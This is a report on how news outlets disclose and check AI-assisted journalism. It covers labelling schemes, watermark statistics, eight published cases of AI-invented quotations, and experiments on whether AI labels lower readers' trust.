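Schell would ask who made the editorial decisions and who the author is, rather than how much AI was used. Editorial decisions include which story to cover, which sources to use, what angle to take and when to publish. Authorship covers how the story is told, such as the order of events and the choice of words. For each task in producing a story, Schell's scheme records whether a person, a machine or both together decided, and how much the task affects editorial control and authorship. The case for disclosure gets stronger as more control passes to the machine.

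The scheme separates the Alder Bridge cases better than a word count would. In the translation, software chooses nearly all the words, but the reporter has already chosen the facts, the angle and the order. In the summary, software writes only three sentences but chooses which facts to treat as most important. In the draft, the reporter chooses the meeting and writes the notes, the software chooses the opening and probably the angle, and the reporter then accepts or changes them.

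The scheme doesn't give a cut-off. Schell intends it as an aid to case-by-case decisions, and two editors could disagree about whether a reporter who accepts the software's angle has made a decision. The scheme also assumes that editors review everything thoroughly before publication, and where they don't, the boxes marked "human" mean little.

Schell's larger proposal is that every article, including those without AI, should carry information about how the newsroom produced it. A notice that appears only on AI articles makes AI look like an exception when it is becoming routine, and it gives readers no information about the journalism. In Schell's words, "Let's stop labelling AI. Let's label journalism." For Alder Bridge, a box headed "How we reported this" could state that no reporter attended and that the minutes were the only source. An AI label alone would omit both facts, which may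 matter more to readers than whether AI wrote the text. The drawback is that the newsroom must fill in the box for every story.

### Labels for journalists or for readers?

Schell noticed in 2024 that readers were largely absent from the 13 policies. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) makes the point more generally. Journalists tend to assume that more detail is more honest and will earn more trust, so they add the reviewer's name, a description of the human oversight and an address for reporting errors. Prajod cites an experiment with 34 news readers in which such detailed notices lowered trust compared with a one-line notice. But a one-line notice leaves readers searching the text for the parts that AI wrote. Prajod also fears that long notices could become a form of deceptive design, in which readers scroll past them, assume that the outlet is being open,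 and learn nothing. No study has tested whether that happens.

The 34 participants did not ask for less information. They proposed six designs:

- a notice with the main steps highlighted, so that readers can take it in at a glance
- a short notice with an information button that opens the details
- one statement for the whole outlet in place of notices on each article
- a bar or shaded page showing the proportion of AI involvement
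- a seal for responsible use, like an organic food label
- a "No AI used" label

Prajod favours designs that let readers choose when to look, and the information button is similar to Schell's layers. The proportion bar is harder to defend because a translated article might be 100% AI by wording and 0% by reporting, and a single percentage would hide that distinction from readers who need it. A "No AI used" label would require an outlet to know what every freelance contributor did, and anyone running a sham news site could copy it. The designs are only suggestions from a small group, and people don't always use the features they ask for.

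Prajod's own paper discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 helped structure and draft the text and that Prajod reviewed and revised all the output. Detailed disclosures like this one did badly in the experiment. Prajod acknowledges the problem and asks whether anyone has tested if such disclosures help readers of research.

### Charters, codes and templates

Several groups have tried to replace this variety with common rules. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism with 16 partners in November 2023. A commission chaired by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa drafted its ten principles. They make outlets accountable for everything they publish and call for independent evaluation of AI systems before journalists use them. They also call on outlets to disclose, alongside the content, any AI use that significantly affects the production or distribution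 of journalism.

In 2024 the network Nordic AI Journalism and Utgivarna, a Swedish publishers' body, issued more practical recommendations, including the "support of" wording. The two groups too call for disclosure when AI has a "significant journalistic impact". According to Schell, they do not define the phrase and leave each company to decide during its editorial process.

Other groups supply text that newsrooms can copy. Poynter, an American journalism institute, published its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* in 2025. FāVS News, a small religion news outlet, uses the template's wording in its *AI Policy*, and The Narwhal, a Canadian outlet, combined material from Poynter and Trusting News in its guidelines of February 2026. Templates save small newsrooms a great deal of work, but outlets with the same policy can still differ in practice.

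The Poynter template explicitly allows newsrooms to publish some AI text without prior human review, such as a chatbot's replies to readers. For such text, it commits the newsroom to safeguards, verified training material and regular monitoring instead. Some outlets produce a lot of this text. Martin Schori, formerly head of AI at the Swedish daily Aftonbladet, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions. Editors could not have read all the answers first, so the usual promise of human review cannot cover them.

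The newest American effort is a revision of the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, its first in 12 years. Noveck (2026) reports in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that the rise of AI was the first reason for the change. The draft has 967 words, 73 more than the current code, and remains voluntary. A text that short is unlikely to settle details such as whether a three-sentence AI summary needs a label.

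It may be deliberately brief, since detailed rules on AI go out of date quickly. Tav Klitgaard, the head of the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that principles last longer than lists of permitted uses. He also called the outlet's policy "not at all important" compared with its ingrained culture, and doubted that anyone ever looked at it. The Wall Street Journal instead aims to review its guidelines every six months. That lets it keep specific rules, but readers and freelancers have to keep up with the changes.

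A written rule does not guarantee compliance. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had invented. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that the article had broken the site's existing policy on AI.

The charters and templates agree that people remain responsible and that readers should be told about significant uses of AI. They set no common threshold for disclosure, no standard label and no penalties. The industry's promises still go beyond the EU transparency rule that began to apply on 2 August 2026, because that rule exempts AI text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) covers the rule.

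### Marks that software can read

Search engines and news aggregators may republish a story without its label if only people can read the label. Publishers can therefore add machine-readable marks. The simplest is *metadata*, which is information stored alongside the text, for example in the code of the web page. Schell recommends recording AI use this way so that other distributors, archives and researchers can find it. But the copy won't include the metadata if a reader pastes two paragraphs about the Alder Bridge pool into a group chat, retypes the article or takes a screenshot.

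A *watermark* survives copying because it is a statistical pattern in the words themselves. In a method that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the program takes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each new token, it uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then nudges the model towards green choices. If the lists are of equal size, a person who knows nothing of them will pick green about half the time. Someone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate how far the total exceeds chance:

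*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and *z* is the excess in standard deviations.

If the nudging raises the green share to 70%, *z* is 0.4√*T*. A 400-token article (about 300 words) then typically scores 8, a 100-token summary 4 and a 25-token sentence 2. Human writing scores 4 or more by chance in about one text in 30,000, and 2 or more in about one in 44. A check strict enough to avoid false accusations will therefore miss most single sentences, even if it works well on whole articles. An AI summary above a human-written story is one of the hardest cases for a watermark because it is so short.

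Editing weakens the pattern further. If an editor changes enough words to bring the green share down to 60%, *z* falls to 0.2√*T*, and the text must be four times as long to reach the same score. So the careful human review that newsroom policies require can erase the evidence that AI wrote the draft. News is also hard to watermark because the model has little freedom in reproducing names, figures and quotations. Watermarking works only if whoever runs the model switches it on.

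A watermark, like a label, does not show whether content is accurate. IBTimes UK's *AI Watermarks Are Coming to Your Feed* (2026) makes this point about the watermarks that new EU and Californian rules call for.

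## How is AI-assisted copy checked, and where has checking failed?

An accurately labelled article can still be false, so newsrooms that use AI also need a way to catch its mistakes. Taken together, their policies describe four steps. The writer tells the editor about any use of AI, somebody traces each claim and quotation to a source, an editor approves the article, and the outlet corrects any mistakes found after publication.

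### The four steps

Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* asks contributors to the American science magazine to tell their editors about any use of generative AI. Disclosure takes a minute and shows the editor which passages to check most closely. It fails if the writer keeps quiet or doesn't know the rule. Tobitt reports that when the Australian site Crikey took down a contributor's articles over the use of ChatGPT, its editor-in-chief admitted that the site had never sent the contributor its guidelines. The Financial Times's code forbids AI in the writing process, but a Harvard professor had AI condense an opinion piece before submitting it to the paper, which added a note only after publication.

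Tracing claims to their sources catches the most errors and takes the most time. Quanta treats AI output as "unvetted source material", so an editor should trust it about as much as a tip from a stranger. If the six-paragraph story about the Alder Bridge swimming pool contains 20 names, figures, dates and quotations, and the editor needs two minutes to find each in the council's records, the check takes 40 minutes. An experienced reporter might write the whole story in that time without AI.

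Careful tracing uses up much of the time AI saves, which gives newsrooms a motive to skimp on it. *From guidelines to architecture*, a 2026 article from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42% reporting time saved.

Copy also has to be checked against the original document. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the Irish branch of the publisher Mediahuis, wrote blog posts about journalism from AI summaries of reports and trusted the summaries. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of 53 posts contained invented quotations. He had attributed some of them to eight people in a special issue of CJR, but none of the eight appeared in it.

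An editor approving copy catches different problems, such as a libel, a missing reply from the person accused, or a claim the editor knows is wrong. In *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*, one magazine editor told Tobitt about receiving a polished 3,000-word submission on a subject the editor knew well, and immediately spotting several things that could not be true. An editor without special knowledge of the subject could have judged only the prose.

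Correction is the last resort, and it works only if somebody notices the error and can reach the outlet. Cyca (2026) reports in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that, the day after publication, a reader asked the Times' reporter on Bluesky about the invented Poilievre quotation, which the reader said was in none of Poilievre's March speeches. The correction came 16 days later, and the Times explained that the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. Cyca points out that by then most of the people who would ever see the article had read the false version.

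### Why a quick read misses invented details

Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. Part of the reason may be that editors freely rewrite an author's sentences but must leave a source's words alone, which makes them less likely to question an invented quotation.

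Editing can even help a fake article get published. In 2026 the journal Science published an article by somebody impersonating the British science journalist Caroline Williams. According to Tobitt, the real Williams saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but several rounds of editing made it publishable. Two of its quotations turned out to come from other writers' stories.

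Readers often notice a human liar's mistakes because something sounds off. A language model produces likely text, so its invented details look like what readers expect. Suppose one of the 20 details in the Alder Bridge story is invented and a hurried editor checks five at random. The chance of catching it is 25%. If three details are invented, the chance of catching at least one is still only about 60%. The real chances are probably lower, because editors tend to check details that look odd.

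People also defer to AI. In a working paper described by the Reuters Institute, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school call the habit of handing judgement over to AI output, especially when it is fluent and confident, "cognitive surrender". In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and their confidence still rose. The participants weren't editors checking news copy, and an editor who is accountable for the copy may take more care. But Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, sees a similar temptation in newsrooms. AI tools often cite their sources, but she told the Institute that "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets".

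### Moving the checks into the software

For an article, the Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Nearly all the newsrooms still treated human review as their main safeguard, and many were struggling to keep it up. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff had to check AI-assisted copy very closely, though they would have been comfortable publishing similar text by a colleague. The work tired them so much that Scroll limited how much AI-assisted copy it expects staff to review. At the Finnish broadcaster YLE, the person then in charge of responsible AI worried about giving the extra checks to middle managers who were already overworked.

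Some of the interviewees are therefore trying to build controls into tools and workflow, so that accuracy depends less on a tired person noticing errors. Raghu has developed the "News Atom", which attaches metadata to each sentence recording its source, whom it quotes and in what context. In the Alder Bridge story, the sentence quoting Ruth Amberley would need a tag pointing to a source, and an editor could search for quotations without one. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether to adopt the idea. However, the tag contains only what somebody entered. The Times attributed its Poilievre quotation to a speech in March, so the sentence would have had a tag and a search for untagged quotations would have missed it.

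A newsroom can also limit the sources an AI tool uses. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot that answers only from selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. It negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built the chatbot, and its own staff evaluate the answers every fortnight. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review by an American research centre, found that newsroom policies rarely cover how to buy AI tools.

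Other controls examine a tool's output across many articles. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which nobody could see in one article but would be obvious in 10,000. This kind of monitoring is much better at catching biases, which repeat, than a single invented quotation. Reuters can also switch a tool off if it goes wrong, its head of product told CJR.

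Automated fact-checking isn't reliable yet, though it would relieve editors most. Axios's standards team keeps testing whether the tool that tidies its reporters' copy can also check facts. In those tests, the tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong.

Staff can also bypass a built-in control. The Danish newspaper Politiken had a tool that wrote fact boxes from its own archive. In May 2025, according to Tobitt, somebody used an open AI tool instead, and the newspaper printed a box with mistakes about an author's prizes and published books. Nobody checked the box afterwards, although Politiken's rules required that too. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because managers are describing their own systems and none of them gives an error rate from before and after a change.

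### Eight failures

The table lists eight cases at established outlets, chosen because they went wrong in different ways. Each date is when the mistake was published or, for CNET and Sports Illustrated, when it became public.

| Outlet | What it published | Who produced it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, January 2023 | 77 finance explainers, 41 of which needed correcting | An in-house AI tool and staff editors | Outside critics |
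| Sports Illustrated, November 2023 | Product reviews by invented authors | AdVon Commerce, a supplier | Futurism, a technology site |
| Chicago Sun-Times, May 2025 | A summer reading list with books that don't exist | A freelancer for the syndicator King Features | Readers |
| Wired, May 2025 | A story on online weddings with people who don't seem to exist | A fake freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard" | Wired's own staff |
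| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Invented quotations from a software engineer | A staff reporter | The engineer |
| New York Times, April 2026 | An invented quotation from Pierre Poilievre | Its Canada bureau chief | A reader |
| Sacramento Bee, April 2026 | An article that confused different women's accounts of sexual assault | An in-house AI tool, with review by staff reporters | An editor, according to the owner |
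| Berlingske, May 2026 | Invented quotations, passages and people | A staff journalist | Somebody who alerted the paper |

The newsrooms at Sports Illustrated and the Sun-Times did not check the text at all. Sports Illustrated's product reviews came with author biographies and photographs, and one of the photographs was for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. Tobitt reports that AdVon, which supplied the reviews, had assured the magazine's publisher, Arena Group, that people wrote everything and that AdVon screened its content with AI-detection software. AdVon said the false names protected its writers' privacy. Two people told Futurism that AI had written the articles. Whether or not it had, a single request to speak to an author would have exposed the biographies as false. Arena removed the articles and ended the partnership.

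The Chicago Sun-Times printed an AI-generated summer reading list in "Heat Index", a 64-page guide it had bought from King Features. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* recounts that the list recommended *Tidewater*, a novel Isabel Allende never wrote. King Features barred its freelancers from using AI, but the writer used it without telling anyone. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the writer did not check the results. The Sun-Times then published the section without editorial review and without disclosing that it came from a third party.

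The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same guide. Fortune (2025) quotes the Inquirer's publisher as saying that the paper had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years, and that the newsroom plays no part in producing it. That arrangement was reasonable when the material carried little risk. King Features dropped the freelancer, and the Sun-Times now requires bought-in editorial content to meet its own standards and state its source.

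Wired's rule was that stories by first-time contributors should generally get both a fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, but the Blanchard story got neither. Blanchard answered the editor's notes promptly and pleasantly. Suspicion arose only afterwards, when Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. Closer checking of its details and more correspondence with Blanchard confirmed the suspicion, and Wired retracted the story.

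Blanchard's case shows a gap in the four steps, which all assume that the writer is a real person who could be held to account. Editors who turned such writers away had looked into the person as well as the text. Tobitt reports that one editor rejected a vague pitch from Blanchard and invented an example of a suitable interviewee to explain what was missing. Blanchard replied by proposing to interview the invented person. Another editor started asking freelancers for proof of their interviewees' identity.

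Past publication is poor evidence of a writer's identity. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen articles by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona. The editor-in-chief of Policy Options accepted one because other outlets had already published Robson, and later called this "a form of trust cascade". The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. That would stop most personas, but it also excludes honest writers who live far away.

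Ars Technica, the New York Times and Berlingske all published quotations that journalists had taken from AI tools without checking them against the source. The Ars Technica reporter, who was working while ill, tried to extract exact quotations from an engineer's blog post with an AI tool. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so the reporter pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. A paraphrase ended up in the reporter's notes as a quotation, and nobody compared it with the blog post. The site withdrew the article after two days, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

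Ars Technica's written rule had allowed AI-generated material to appear only as a clearly labelled demonstration, which didn't obviously cover a reporter's notes. The site has since barred its staff from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source. The new rule removes the risky step, but it also bans a fairly useful way of searching long documents.

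A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the bureau chief had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with its own summary presented as a transcript. Watching the video would have exposed the mistake. The paper's policy requires any use of generative AI to begin with facts that its journalists have vetted, and requires editors to review the result. But an editor who saw a named politician, a dated speech and an angry quotation had little reason to look further.

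Soon afterwards, the Times emailed all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, which Pugliese reproduces in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. A spokesperson told CJR that the email's timing was unrelated to the error, which a staff member had made.

Berlingske bans AI for writing articles but allows it for research and summaries. One of its journalists wanted a summary of experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article but, according to Tobitt, the article never reached the AI tool, which produced quotations anyway. The paper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations. In both this case and the one at Ars Technica, the journalists had the source in writing, so a simple text search for each quotation could have caught the error.

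The failures at CNET and the Sacramento Bee are more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because people reviewed the text and still missed the errors. CNET's editors outlined its finance explainers, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. After critics pointed out errors in one article, CNET audited all 77 explainers and corrected 41. Most corrections were minor, such as fixing transposed numbers and incomplete company names, but a few articles needed substantial changes. CNET paused the tool and made its AI notices more prominent.

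The Bee's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. The company tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", and requires the reporters who wrote the original story to review each new version. CJR reports that, in an article about women who had accused a congressman of sexual assault, the reporters reviewed and approved a sentence that merged different women's experiences. Every detail in such a sentence can match the reporters' notes, so a reviewer also has to check whose experience each detail describes.

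The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR says appears to breach McClatchy's policy. McClatchy says the change clarified which anonymous witness had made a statement. CJR also suggests that the tool had added to the reporters' workload, because they now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

### Who made the mistakes, and who found them

Outsiders appear to have spotted six of the eight errors. Wired found its own, and the Bee may have too. Staff produced the text in five cases, and suppliers or freelancers did in three. The cases were chosen for variety, so that split means little. The full tracker that Tobitt keeps for Press Gazette is a better guide.

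As of October 2026 the tracker had 33 entries. Freelancers, guest writers or suppliers produced the text in 15, and in two more, reporters quoted fake experts. Staff or management were responsible in 14. The other two are a doctored picture from a Thai police station's Facebook page and a book list in the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar. The tracker does not identify the list's author.

Only three entries clearly credit the outlet's own editors with the discovery. Editors at Wired and the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious over payment, and those at The Grind, a Toronto magazine, over a restaurant writer who turned out not to live in Canada. The Grind caught its fakes before printing them. In most of the other entries, readers, rival journalists or people whose words or names the articles had misused raised the alarm. Outside contributors account for about half of the known cases,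 and routine editing rarely exposed anyone.

Published scandals are a biased sample of errors. They leave out errors that editors catch before publication, which makes checking look worse than it is, and errors that nobody notices, which makes it look better. Large national titles have more readers to spot their mistakes, and rivals gain more by exposing them. Outlets may also be more willing to publicise a freelancer's failings than a senior employee's. Cyca argues that dismissing a freelancer lets a publication show high standards without examining its own processes.

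In 2024 a staff reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a small Wyoming newspaper, used AI to write stories with invented quotations, including some attributed to the state's governor. According to Fortune (2024), the governor's staff learned of them only when CJ Baker, a reporter for another paper, rang to ask. People without a press office, such as small-town councillors, would be less likely to find out.

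Checking a whole body of work avoids some of this bias. CNET corrected 53% of its AI-assisted articles after an audit, and the Dutch freelancer who examined Vandermeersch's blog found invented quotations in 28% of the posts. B.T. reports that the consultant who cleared the Berlingske journalist's other work found only small mistakes, unrelated to AI, in four articles. But all three reviews began because someone had already caught an error.

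Waugh and Ponsford (2026) were more systematic in *Faces of fakery*. They took 50 articles from each of five British news brands, choosing articles that quoted experts, and found more experts who were probably fake. They selected the five brands because earlier research had found that each had published such material, so the results can't be generalised to the British press as a whole. The American newspaper audit's search for invented claims in 200 articles is the closest thing to an unprompted check, but it can't show how well the four steps work because the researchers didn't know which of those articles an editor had checked.

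## Do labels make readers trust the news less?

Readers can see an AI label on a story but not whether an editor checked it. Most people say they want these labels, yet in many experiments readers trusted a labelled story or its publisher less. The loss of trust was small in most of the experiments and too small to detect in some.

### What readers say they want

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that only 12% of people across nine countries are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which surveyed people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States.

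Unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Of those who used it for news, 72% trusted the answers. People may accept a chatbot they chose to consult but dislike a newspaper that uses one to do its work. The 12% figure also concerns news made with no human involvement, which few newsroom policies allow, so it is a poor guide to how readers will react to a note that software translated an article.

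Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* cites earlier research in which 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about their use of AI, and 87% said it was important to know why a journalist chose to use it.

In *Transparency is More Than a Label*, Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 21 Dutch people in the summer of 2024 to find out what a disclosure should contain. Participants wanted the notice where they would expect the author's name and the date, in a contrasting colour, and many wanted it at the start of the article. They wanted more explanation for articles on politics than on sport. One thought that using AI to polish a text or verify its sources might need no notice, and another proposed grades running from "low" AI use to fully generated. Several doubted that readers would notice a small icon among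 the social media buttons. Participants may have been stricter than usual because they had just looked at examples from websites flagged as AI-generated news, including a story that Ukraine's president had bought a yacht with American aid.

### A small penalty for the outlet

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon report an early experiment on how readers respond to the labels they ask for. Each of 1,483 Americans read one of three articles generated by software from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. The byline named an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". Some participants saw a label above the first paragraph stating that the outlet had used AI to generate the article. Others saw a list of links to the original news reports at the end,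 both the label and the links, or neither. All participants read AI-generated text, so any difference between the groups came from the label or the links.

Participants who saw no AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who saw one rated it at 5.5. The standard deviation was about 2.3, so the gap is roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. A random participant who saw no label would be more trusting than a random participant who saw one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Ratings of the article itself hardly differed. Average accuracy ratings on a four-point scale were 2.06 without the label and 2.03 with it, and fairness ratings were just as close.

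The label lowered trust mainly among people who were not given the list of sources. The list did not significantly raise trust by itself.

The label lowered trust among people who trusted the news most to begin with and those who knew most about how journalists work. An outlet that labels its AI use therefore risks losing the trust of these readers. People who distrust journalists gave about the same ratings with or without the label, although Toff and Simon had expected them to see a machine as an improvement.

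The true penalty may be somewhat larger than 0.4 points, because the name "Intelligent Press" might have hinted at AI even without a label. Among participants who saw no label and left a comment, 19% mentioned AI. But the sample may have pushed the estimate the other way. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general. Such people tend to trust the news more, so they have more trust to lose.

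At the end, 81% of those who had seen no label and 84% of those who had seen one said that news organisations should alert readers to AI use. Most wanted an explanatory note. A few thought newsrooms should not use AI.

### Labels on real stories

Trusting News then worked with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms put notices on stories they had made with AI's help, usually explaining how they had used it and how a journalist had reviewed the result. Each notice linked to a survey, in which 42% of respondents said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely.

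Nobody in the survey saw the same story without the notice, so it recorded only what readers believed the notice had done to them. These figures therefore can't be compared directly with the drop of 0.4 points, though they sound far worse. People with strong feelings about AI were also the most likely to click. Four-fifths of those who answered had a university degree, 92% were white, and 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI.

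The survey and the experiments also give different results on who reacts worst. In the survey, people who distrusted the news reported the most damage. In the first of two randomised tests that Trusting News also ran, trust fell most among people who trusted the news. This is probably because readers with little trust in news can't lose much more of it, but will still report being put off.

The first test had 3,995 participants, who read stories from an invented outlet. The notices described one of three uses of AI: transcribing interviews, analysing documents, or writing a first draft that a person later revised. The notices about transcription and document analysis each lowered trust in the outlet by a small but statistically significant amount. The drafting notice also lowered it, but not significantly. This difference in significance doesn't show that readers mind transcription more than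 drafting, because random variation can easily make one small effect significant and another not.

The second test, with 2,008 participants, used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today and named the outlets. A notice about an AI summary lowered trust slightly, again not significantly, while a notice about translation made almost no difference. It's hard to say why the penalty was smaller than in the first test, because the AI's tasks were milder, the outlets were real, and the notices linked to the outlets' AI policies.

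### Which uses cost the most?

In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) compared disclosures of different AI tasks in a conjoint experiment with 683 people. This method randomly varies several features of an item at once to estimate how much each one affects people's choices or ratings. Every task-specific disclosure lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news, though by differing amounts. This conflicts with the translation result from the second Trusting News test, possibly because of the method. Comparing features in a conjoint experiment draws people's attention to each one, whereas someone reading an article may barely notice a disclosure.

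Mattis and colleagues also sorted participants into five profiles with different preferences about disclosure. Political position and knowledge of how journalists use AI affected how strongly people reacted. An average penalty can therefore combine a strong reaction in one group with none in another.

### "Generated", "assisted" or "influenced"

The wording of a label can matter more than its presence. In Florida State University's *The Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News Credibility*, Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger showed 415 Americans a short story about a clothing trend, presented as either a Reuters article or a post on a marketing company's blog. The label read "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", and a footnote explained the terms.

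Participants rated the story's credibility on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it 5.0 when the label read "influenced", 4.4 when it read "assisted" and 3.9 when it read "generated". The gap between "influenced" and "generated" is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, over four times the effect Toff and Simon found. Ratings of the publisher's credibility did not differ significantly between the labels, though people rated Reuters higher than the blog.

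Merle and colleagues conclude that "AI-influenced" suits publishers best, provided it is accurate. That condition matters because the term is vague enough for a publisher to apply to nearly anything. Labelling the Alder Bridge story "AI-influenced", when a model wrote it from the minutes, would protect the site's credibility by misleading its readers. The experiment had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether "AI-influenced" lowers trust compared with no label. It also left out the 85 people who failed a check on what they had seen, including 53 who could not correctly name the label.

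### Does explaining more help?

The evidence on longer notices is contradictory. In the first Trusting News test, confidence in the outlet rose as the notice added how the newsroom had used AI, that a person had reviewed the result, and why. But confidence was highest with no notice or with a notice that no AI was involved. The "No AI used" label that some readers have asked for appears to have raised confidence little or not at all compared with no notice.

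Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small laboratory study that Prajod's paper on label design drew on. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and dropped six who had overlooked a notice about AI use. The remaining 34 each attended three sessions of four short articles that ChatGPT had written or lightly altered. The first session had no notices. In the other two, 16 people saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", while 18 saw a paragraph that listed the steps in which AI took part, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

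| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers paid a token to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The differences in trust are tiny. The only reliable drop was for lifestyle articles with detailed notices, and political articles showed no reliable drop. The subscription figures fell more sharply but are based on few answers: 17 of 34 without a notice, 14 of 32 with a one-line notice and 10 of 36 with a detailed notice. The overall difference between no notice and a detailed one just missed statistical significance. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so boredom or growing suspicion could explain part of the fall.

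The two notices differed in content as well as length. For lightly altered articles, the one-line notice described AI as adding "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed notice listed structuring, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks, which makes AI's role sound much larger. Some readers may have reacted to what they learned about that role.

The Trusting News test deserves more weight on whether explanation reassures people because it had over a hundred times as many participants. Of the 34 readers Prajod and colleagues studied, 22 preferred the detailed notice, even though such notices were associated with fewer subscriptions. Most of the 11 who preferred the single line wanted the option to open further details.

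Readers often miss details hidden behind an icon, however. In the second Trusting News test, more than 80% of people noticed a disclosure in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. For translations, the figure was 26%. Trusting News suggests that a notice readers must click on could be a good compromise, since it draws less unwanted attention. But if most readers miss a notice, it avoids reducing their trust mainly because they don't learn that AI was used.

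### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what readers imagine when they see "AI". The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports two experiments by Altay and Gilardi of the University of Zurich, with nearly 2,000 participants. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was just as large when a person had written the headline and the label was wrong. Participants assumed that AI had written the articles entirely, and Prajod and colleagues add that Altay and Gilardi attributed the aversion to the belief that nobody had supervised the software.

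If so, a label's effect depends on how much human work readers assume went into the article. "Generated" suggests that no journalist was involved, while "influenced" suggests that a journalist used AI as a tool. A sentence about human review corrects that assumption, which would explain why explanations helped in the larger test.

The outlet's reputation matters too. Someone reading "Intelligent Press" for the first time knows only that it uses AI, so the label strongly affects their opinion of it. A regular reader of USA Today already has an opinion, which one label is unlikely to change. This may also explain why the label lowered readers' opinion of the outlet but not of the article in Toff and Simon's experiment, while the label's wording affected opinions of the article but not of the outlet in the Florida State experiment. But that experiment's marketing blog was also little known,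 and its credibility did not depend on which label readers saw. The Florida State experiment also had no unlabelled group, so it could not detect damage to the publisher that all three labels caused equally.

Participants in these experiments saw AI notices once, or a few times within an hour, while real readers may see them every week. Readers may be shocked by the first notice in a familiar newspaper but no longer read the notices by the fiftieth, in which case the experiments would overstate the lasting loss of trust. The Trusting News survey offers some support for this, as over 40% of respondents who used AI at least weekly said a notice made them trust the story more. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so regular exposure may not be the cause. Comfort with fully AI-made news also remains very low, although chatbot use has more than tripled in two years.

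### What readers do, and what happens when they find out later

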